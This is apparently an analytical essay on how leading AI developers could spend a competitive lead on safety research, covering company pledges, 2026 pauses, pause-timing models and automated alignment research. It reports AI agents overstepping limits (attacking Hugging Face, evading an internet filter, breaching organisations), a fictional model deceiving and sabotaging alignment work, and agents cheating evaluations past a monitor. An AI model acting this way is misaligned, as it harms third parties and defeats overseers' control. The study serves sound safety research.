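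Mowshowitz thinks this gives up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, even if it had reserved the right to change them. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before going ahead with a model that the old policy would have stopped. But he expects the reversal to make it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for companies to coordinate with one another or with governments. Other companies have an easy excuse for not making such a commitment if the company best known for caution can't keep one.

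Karnofsky's point about the old wording answers the charge of deception well, but it is less convincing on the worry about coordination. When restraint is worthwhile only if rivals also show it, each developer has to believe the others, and a rival that has watched Anthropic withdraw one promise has less reason to rely on the next. But leaving in place a pledge that Anthropic didn't intend to honour would have misled rivals as they made their own plans. The new promise is more credible because it requires Anthropic to give up less, but it also covers far fewer situations.

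### What OpenAI and Google promise if rivals are careless

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer, but the minimum this sets for OpenAI's standards drops with those of its least careful rival. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules.

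Google DeepMind set a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, warning that its own adoption of the protections might depend on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It recommended the protections to the whole industry, saying they would protect society only if all those organisations did so. It did not require itself to stay ahead of the least careful company.

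Both exceptions allow a developer to do less when its rivals are careless. Among these promises, only Anthropic's requires the developer to do more when it has a lead.

### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety research team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then. *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced the pledge, gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead the team.

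The team lasted less than one year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. For the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Jeremy Kahn interviewed about half a dozen people who knew how the team had worked. They said that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team had never received close to the promised 20 per cent of compute. The sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

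OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. Kahn's sources didn't know whether it meant a fifth each year or a fifth spread over four years, in which case most of the compute might come at the end. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its compute doubled every year, it would have 16 times as much by July 2027, and 20 per cent of the original amount would be 1.25 per cent of the new total.

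In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20 per cent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This version doesn't mention the 2023 baseline, which could make it more generous, but "safety efforts" could include filtering a chatbot's answers or testing a product before release, which aren't necessarily safety research. OpenAI published no accounts that outsiders could use to check either version.

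Reliable figures for safety staff are also scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term dangers of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) reports that its team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and another 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, but the team's share of the company's staff rose only if the rest of the company grew more slowly.

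Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That could mean a tenth or a half, and those efforts include informing the public and arguing for regulation as well as safety research. Unless developers regularly publish figures that use the same definition of safety research, outsiders can't tell whether a developer with a longer lead spends more of its resources on it.

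### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's 2026 pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt further development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards, so the August measures were at least partly in line with an earlier promise.

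On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI used the pause in training mainly to contain its agents and strengthen its controls. The breach also led to some research by METR, which found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Other developers can use findings like these to design safer tests, but METR could have investigated the incident without the pause.

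Anthropic's Fable 5 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's best released model on the public rankings that August, so OpenAI had no public lead to give up, although it may have had a private one with Astra. It began to release Astra on 3 September and narrowly regained first place. The August pause may have delayed Astra by a few weeks, but OpenAI didn't lose its position as a result. The pause was mostly for repairs after an accident, and it produced some research as a by-product.

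The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Press Trust of India linked this decision to the September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming, but said it would do so once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

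A few days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Because OpenAI had also stopped training, it probably gave up some capability as well as sales.

Astra's narrow lead disappeared that autumn, but the pause can't have been the cause. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which matched Astra, on 22 September, two days after the incident, and Google announced Argon on 30 September. Both companies must have trained their models before OpenAI paused. The pause may have deprived OpenAI of the chance to regain the lead with GPT-6.1 Astra.

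OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage when it was least able to absorb one. But it paused after repeated failures, and it planned to resume when its agents were under better control. Finding out why a model exceeds its permissions or developing a general method to prevent it would be safety research, but closing a gap in an internet filter wouldn't be. OpenAI's public explanation concerned new safeguards, which could involve either kind of work, so the pause is weak evidence of a developer spending its lead on safety research.

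### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, the Anadolu Agency reported. On 31 August, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused training on some of the riskier tasks for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. The halt and the pause were targeted repairs, and there is no sign that they slowed Anthropic's releases.

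No accident forced the company's next pause. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most costly was postponing pretraining of Anthropic's next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He denied that a security incident or a specific concern had prompted it, and promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

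UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale capability research, which Amodei expected to make up for some but not all of the delay. If that research leads to better training methods, the January model will start from a better position than the November one would have.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and model operations teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These specialists would otherwise be making the next model more capable. The table sorts the work Anthropic described.

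| Work | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models | Security against the theft of weights and training methods |
| Repairs of more than 18,000 internal security problems | Security |
| In-house replacements for software from other companies | Security |
| Better training tasks and pretraining data | A better-aligned next model, and research if the lessons apply to later ones |
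| Checks on whether major new algorithms are safe and leave models easy to monitor | Probably research, since the results could apply to many models |
| A 14-day wait before a newly trained model helps with research on its successors | Time for testing |

Much of this is security work rather than safety research, although the two can support each other. A developer that gives up six weeks of its lead and prevents a theft that would have shortened that lead by four months ends up further ahead, and could later use the extra time for research. Safety researchers may also be able to study a dangerous model more freely on computers that make it hard to steal.

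The six-week delay is short, but Anthropic did not have a long lead. At the recent pace of the ECI, six weeks of progress equals about 1.6 points, less than the error in a typical score. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that their best models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size, and could use up all of a lead over OpenAI or Google.

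Anthropic's written policy didn't require any of this. The company had no clear evidence that its rivals were far behind, and it hadn't announced that all of them could make strong safety arguments. The most it had promised in such a situation was to strongly consider a pause. It dropped its old pledge in February and still slowed down in November. But as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports, Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so rivals can't count on Anthropic to repeat them.

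Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay came as Anthropic faced growing criticism from the AI safety community. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading can't show that the delay caused the rise, particularly so soon after a record share offering, but it does suggest that a listed developer can announce a short delay without an immediate fall in its share price.

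Rivals had little time to respond in public. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a future rule setting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. They didn't propose a delay to match Anthropic's, but OpenAI had already paused much of its own work in September, so this doesn't show that it meant to exploit Anthropic's delay.

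Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts this only in part in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes gives something up to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find that out.

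Evaluators working inside the company could help check how it uses the six weeks. Anthropic has promised them access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but reports that neither has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with full access could see, for example, whether a former pretraining specialist was studying how models deceive people or only working on password security.

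Of the 2026 pauses, Anthropic's delay comes closest to spending a lead on safety research. The company chose it without an accident prompting it, gave up capability work and moved people who could do research. It is unclear how large the lead is and how much of the work is research. The staff transfers could matter more than the delay. If 100 people work on alignment for six weeks, they will do about 12 person-years of work, but if they stay for a year they will do 100, even if pretraining starts on time in January.

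## When to spend the lead and how much of it

Six weeks of safety research may achieve far more once AI systems can do most of it. A developer with a short lead therefore has a reason to save it until its models are good researchers. But by then the models are also more dangerous, and the developer will have built them with less safety knowledge than an earlier pause would have given it.

### From ten years to almost none

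Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need. With less political will, there is less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
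| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none |

Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which almost nobody works on the problem and the main task is to create more political will. He roughly estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the leaders and employees of AI companies.

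Only Plan C relies on the leader spending its own lead. Under Plans A and B, governments provide the time. Under Plan D, the company's leadership won't slow down, so the team does what it can with a little compute. According to *Ten people on the inside*, about ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company.

The AI Futures Project has since turned Plan A into a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Thomas Larsen as one of the scenario's six authors. He and Greenblatt also drafted a roadmap for Plan C.

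### A roadmap for a leader with a few months

Greenblatt and Larsen assume that a responsible company is one to 12 months ahead. Its leaders will slow down for several months to prevent an AI takeover, but they lean towards carrying on and will accept a large risk to improve their chance of winning. The roadmap has four phases:

1. The company prepares until AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold. Before then, its models are too weak to pose a major existential risk or to transform safety research.
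2. It keeps building more capable models and has them do as much safety work as it can. By now a model might be scheming, which means hiding its real goals while it works against its developers, so the company also needs precautions against its own models.
3. It pauses when its models are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety work. It spends most of its lead here, making those models trustworthy and good at safety research.
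4. It hands off. From then on, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions, with the rest of the lead in reserve.

The threshold for pausing depends only on a model's ability, so a badly misaligned model can reach it, and the company uses the pause to correct the misalignment. Models may also reach the threshold late. If they are poor at conceptual work that is hard to check, they may already have sped up capability research enormously by the time they can take over safety research.

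The reserve matters because rivals are still advancing. If the AI systems find a way to align their successors without much delay, the company can share it with everyone. If the safety tax stays high, rivals that are racing hard won't accept the slowdown. The AI systems then have to stay ahead despite being slowed themselves, or find some way to stop the rivals, such as regulation or sabotage. Even a one-month reserve lasts five months if the safety tax holds the leader to 80 per cent of its rival's speed.

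The company would also use AI labour to gain more time, for example by designing ways to verify international agreements or by showing governments the dangers. If that worked, it could move the company from Plan C towards Plan A or B.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough, work-in-progress draft. It does not give high assurance of safety, and they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows it. They recommend it only as a good use of limited time. They expect real companies to do worse, by building models well past the threshold and then keeping people nominally in charge until events move too fast for those people to follow.

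### Pausing late or pausing early

The main argument for a late pause is that AI labour multiplies the amount of safety work done each month. Researchers can also study systems that closely resemble the ones they worry about, so their findings are more likely to apply. Greenblatt and Larsen don't extend this argument much beyond the handoff threshold. Past that point, they expect that people's ability to check the work will limit research, and smarter models wouldn't help if they had to wait for people to catch up.

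An early pause reduces the danger of all later development, including the development that leads up to the threshold. It also leaves more room for error, because capability can jump between one model and the next, and a company that plans to stop exactly at the threshold may find it has already passed it. A company that waits may also lose its lead to theft or a rival's good idea before using any of it.

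Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, keeps one month in reserve and pauses for the other five. It can pause now, when AI makes its safety researchers three times as productive, or just before the handoff, when AI makes them ten times as productive. Pausing now yields the equivalent of 5 × 3 = 15 months of unaided research, while pausing just before the handoff yields 5 × 10 = 50. The developer also does some safety research while building models, but the amount is about the same in both cases.

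To estimate the risk, we can assume that the handoff ends in catastrophe 40 per cent of the time without the extra research, and that every 12 months' worth of research halves the risk of whatever follows. Research from the early pause makes both the climb and the handoff safer, while research from the late pause helps only with the handoff.

| Risk of the climb without extra research | Overall risk, early pause | Overall risk, late pause | Overall risk, two months early and three late |
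|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 7% | 8% |
| 10% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| 23% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 30% | 27% | 32% | 25% |

The late pause beats the early one unless the climb is quite dangerous. But splitting the lead between the two does about as well as a late pause when the climb is fairly safe, and better than either single pause when it isn't. The first few months of research at each stage remove the most danger, so a developer has good reason to split its lead if it is unsure how dangerous the climb will be.

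The choice between an early and a late pause depends heavily on the productivity figures. If people have to check everything, AI might make researchers only four times as productive during the late pause, instead of ten. The late pause is then better than the early one only if the risk from the climb is below about 8 per cent. All these numbers are illustrative, and no developer knows the real ones.

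### Exceptions to the late pause

A developer with a large lead can pause early and still have enough time at the threshold. Greenblatt and Larsen think this is unlikely under Plan C. They also consider stopping earlier if the company can't keep its models under control until it reaches the threshold, but by default they would accept some of that risk to get more time before the handoff.

Poor security can let a leader slow down while losing little of its lead. Suppose that Chinese developers advance mainly by stealing American models and methods. When the Americans slow down, there is less to steal, so the Chinese slow down too. If a leader six months ahead drops to half its rival's old pace, and the rival then falls to 60 per cent of its old pace, the gap closes by a tenth of a month each month and the lead lasts 60 months. If the rival had kept its old pace, the lead would have lasted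 12 months. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that in this situation American companies could match the pace China can manage without theft, perhaps without ever fully pausing. The American companies would have to coordinate, because otherwise a domestic rival would take the lead. China's progress without theft would also have to be slow.

It may make sense for a company to go beyond the threshold before handing off, for example if it can reliably prevent scheming in more capable models but still has other research to finish. Under Plan D, if the company won't stop, the safety team may have to do its most important research with whatever more powerful model comes next.

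The most drastic alternative is to stop building more capable models and let rivals pass. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation", and it is what Carlsmith means by dropping out. The company could put all its staff and compute into safety research and preparation for a handoff, and would give its methods to whichever rival carried out the handoff. The sacrifice would also show governments and competitors that the company was serious.

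Its weakness is that the new leader might not use those methods, or might use them badly. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that companies should be suspicious of this objection because it gives them a convenient reason to keep going. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to be overtaken, but they find it quite plausible that agreeing will look obviously right in hindsight.

### When research might not be productive

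Greenblatt and Larsen's argument for waiting depends on AI making safety research much more productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when to pause if nobody knows how productive that research is. It again uses the scenario of an 18-month takeoff period with a 75 per cent risk at full speed. Even Gan's earliest pause comes only after AI has automated software engineering.

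In this model, the first month of a pause reduces the cumulative hazard by roughly

mA − w,

where A is the hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for that month. At the start, with the usual safety share, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117. It falls as the frontier advances, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the danger lies ahead. From month 15.9 a pause adds more danger than it removes. If the developer moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, the starting value is 0.255 and the pause remains worthwhile until month 16.7.

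Research tools improve and knowledge fades over time, and both are reasons for a developer to wait before spending its lead. Gan tests these reasons with a 12-month pause in which the developer uses its capability compute for safety research, then resumes its old pace.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
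|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early findings also go out of date, and even then it gains just three points. This result seems to contradict the roadmap because a 12-month pause is unusually long. If early findings keep their value, a year of research at the start already removes 89 per cent of the later hazard, leaving little for better tools to remove.

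The result changes if the developer can pause for only five months. Under Gan's equations, pausing at the start leaves a 43 per cent risk. The calculations here hold the full-speed hazard at each date fixed. Pausing at month 12 lowers the risk to 33 per cent if safety research becomes ten times as productive by the end of the takeoff period and early findings keep their value. If productivity only triples, pausing at the best date lowers the risk by less than two percentage points compared with pausing immediately. A short lead is therefore worth saving if AI makes safety research much more productive.

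Pausing too late is much worse than pausing too soon. Under the same tenfold assumption, a five-month pause at month 15 leaves a risk of 38 per cent, and one at month 17 leaves 59 per cent. Three-quarters of the risk at full speed falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. A developer that can't tell exactly where it is on this path should plan to pause well before the calculated best point.

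### Promising both safety and speed

A developer or regulator may want to promise that danger will never exceed a fixed ceiling and that progress won't be delayed so long that a rival takes over. Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies, and allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late.

If the developer had no safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. In the baseline, each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute on safety research, for a total of 17.2 months (figures are rounded). The developer has 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as in the baseline, the developer cannot keep both promises on any schedule.

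Gan proposes that the developer put all its compute into safety research for 12 months and then follow its original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety research. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the baseline, and at that level the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money.

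If research reaches the baseline productivity, a less extreme version needs only 7.5 months of learning and leaves customers with 39 per cent of compute afterwards. Over five years, customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of their services, although they lose about half of it in the first two years.

Few leaders can delay for a year. If the permitted delay is six months, the minimum productivity rises from 0.57 to 0.72 times the baseline by the same calculation, and learning first and then building would require 0.91. A leader with a short lead can therefore promise this much safety only if it is fairly sure that its research will work.

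Even if the research produced nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes more quickly through the levels where its models are most dangerous. From month 12.8, a pause without useful research raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on Gan's assumption that training the next model is no more dangerous when a developer does it faster. If faster training is more dangerous, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit.

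This model represents the rival only as the 12-month limit, so the rival can't respond to what the leader does. The model also stops counting danger once AI surpasses the best human experts. If danger continues after that, a later pause becomes more attractive, because what researchers learn during it also reduces the danger in the years that follow.

### A lead spent at the last moment

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down, spends its whole lead, and still comes out ahead.

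In autumn 2027 OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, already runs much of the company's daily work. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, confirms that Agent-4 has been deceiving the company, and shuts the model down.

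Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow, but making it safer has also made it much less capable. It speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain started with a two-month lead and has lost it by December. In January it has Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the company has taken roughly three months to get back to the same level with a system it can trust.

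OpenBrain regains its lead because the US government intervenes. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, while DeepCent has 10 per cent. American cyberattacks also slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent at first and 40 per cent later. By February 2028 OpenBrain's next model speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. A company without that help would have been level with its rival, or behind it, by the time it finished its safety work.

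The story illustrates why a developer might wait. According to *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking, and hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. But OpenBrain waits much too long. It needs help from Agent-4, which it already distrusts, to train Safer-1. It also discovers Agent-4's sabotage partly by luck, when some copies do better alignment work after researchers add random noise to them.

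DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but isn't in a position to do a similar rebuild. It chooses a quick alignment method that everyone in the room thinks will probably work, and its model stays misaligned. OpenBrain's research makes its own models safer but doesn't remove the danger from DeepCent.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offer this course as their best guess at how people might stay in control after such a bad start, not as a recommendation. Even in this scenario, the people in charge never become certain that their AI is aligned. When OpenBrain builds its first superintelligence in April 2028, earlier AI systems have written most of the safety case and the tests, and the human researchers disagree about whether this one is aligned.

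## What research the time can buy

A developer that pauses can switch its chips to safety research the same day and put thousands of AI agents to work on it soon after. But it can't turn a newcomer into an experienced safety researcher in two weeks, or finish a three-week experiment in one week. How much a month's pause improves safety therefore depends on whether the research mainly needs computing, people or calendar time.

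### From months to experiments

If researchers want to know which of 100 training methods best stops a model from lying, they can try all 100 at once. If they discover that a model is hiding something, they have to work out why, change its training and test it again, and each step depends on the one before. More chips let them try more ideas in each round, but only more time gives them more rounds:

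number of rounds = length of pause / length of one round.

The number of research rounds that fit in a pause depends on how long each round takes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and each agent finished one roughly every hour and a half. At that rate, one agent could complete more than 600 rounds in a six-week pause. But some harder failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. If a round takes ten days, a six-week pause allows four rounds and a five-month pause allows 15. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

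Engineers who move from capability teams to safety research also need time to become useful. They already know how to train and test models, but they may have to learn how to design an experiment on deception, and experienced colleagues have to teach them. Suppose a developer moves 100 engineers who need four weeks to become useful, and 50 safety researchers spend half their time during those weeks helping them. A six-week pause then adds 100 × 2 − 50 × 2 = 100 person-weeks of safety research. A 20-week pause is just over three times as long but adds 15 times as much, 100 × 16 − 100 = 1,500 person-weeks. If the developer moved the engineers four weeks before the pause, they would contribute 600 person-weeks even in a six-week pause.

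Each extra person or agent also tends to add less, because many of them have similar ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 per cent of the methods against sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) used the same basic technique. Even with varied ideas, the best attempt improves more and more slowly as the number of attempts grows. If the quality of methods follows a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above.

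AI labour probably speeds up safety research less than capability research, because safety results are harder to check. Greenblatt's rough estimate is that the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in capability research raised to the power of 0.6. AI that makes capability researchers 15 times as fast would then make safety researchers only about five times as fast (15^0.6 ≈ 5).

### What to buy first

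Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks developers should prioritize catching misaligned models. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he compares this to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer trains a model and audits it in several ways at once. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the cause, go back to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again. Once a model passes, the developer starts using it but keeps watching for new signs. Anthropic did something like this with Claude 3.7 when it found that partly trained versions were cheating on programming tasks and reduced the problem by adjusting the training.

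Bowman's loop uses several kinds of research, and a leader could spend its time on any of them.

| Research | What the developer gets | What mainly limits progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden misbehaviour | A way to find models that lie, sabotage work or behave well only when watched | Knowing what to look for, and long runs to find rare failures |
| Interpretability | Evidence from a model's internal workings | Skilled people and imperfect tools |
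| Training methods | Models that misbehave less | The quality of the tests |
| Evidence for a safety case | Grounds for continuing or stopping | Human judgement |
| Methods that rivals can adopt | Less danger from other developers' models | The safety tax |

Tests deserve early funding because without them a developer can't tell whether a training method works. Researchers can check the tests by deliberately training a model to misbehave and seeing whether they detect the misbehavior. Greenblatt and Larsen would give the highest priority to preventing a model from planting its own goals in its successors, followed by preventing it from sabotaging safety research. A developer that shared their priorities would build tests for those two failures before it worked on less serious problems such as rude answers.

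Interpretability can help when a model recognises a test and behaves well during it, because researchers who look inside the model may still find signs of what it is doing. Interpretability can also help them trace bad behaviour to particular training data. But Bowman admits that translating a model's internal workings into ideas like "goal" loses some information, so a worrying result may be ambiguous.

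A developer can do much of the planning for this research before it pauses. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* suggests that detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable when time is short. For a leader with a few months, such a plan would include a ranked list of experiments, with the slowest at the top. A three-month experiment that starts one month into a four-month pause finishes on the last day, leaving no time to act on the results.

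The developer also needs several reliable tests for each kind of failure. When Chen and colleagues let their agents improve a model's score on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. They had to validate every test extensively before the agents could start. A developer that leaves this work until its pause will spend the first weeks of its lead preparing tests, while its agents sit idle or optimize for unreliable scores. It should also save earlier versions of its models so that it can return to one without repeating all the training.

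### What AI agents can already do

Two studies from summer 2026 gave AI agents research to do, with very different results. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues picked ten well-known failures, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each one, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, described them in writing before seeing any results, and tried them on a small open-weight model. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

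(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

If a model was truthful 40 per cent of the time and a method raised this to 70, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five could work for two days for about $960, plus the cost of chips for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

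Those 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' best result was also selected from about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

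In an early trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten failures. Still, a leader that hopes to use each model to align the next needs weaker models to be able to align stronger ones.

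In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder job, with no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

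The agents did all the engineering and began with ideas similar to the original researchers'. But they dropped the ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the papers, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Neither agent produced an acceptable paper when Kirgis and colleagues gave them an extra day, although both still had more than half of their budget for AI models. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems.

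Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Developers have released stronger models since. But the two studies are compatible, because Opus 4.8 was good at improving scores that people had chosen and bad at deciding what was worth investigating. A leader that paused with models like this would get many training methods for known failures and much less help with failures nobody had thought to test for.

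### Why checking can become the limit

AI agents can produce research much faster than people can check it. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. If each one took two hours to check, one expert would need about 80 weeks to check them all.

Suppose that people have to do a fifth of the work on a project themselves, mostly checking, and that AI does the rest s times as fast as people would. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

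1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s).

The project becomes 3.6 times as fast for s = 10 and 4.8 times as fast for s = 100. It never becomes more than five times as fast, however fast the AI gets.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that automation may also lead companies to employ fewer human researchers, which would leave fewer people to check it.

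AI systems can check each other's work, but somebody has to decide how far to trust them. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, while some tried to disguise forbidden training data. None tried very hard to avoid detection, so the low number is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work against an agent that did.

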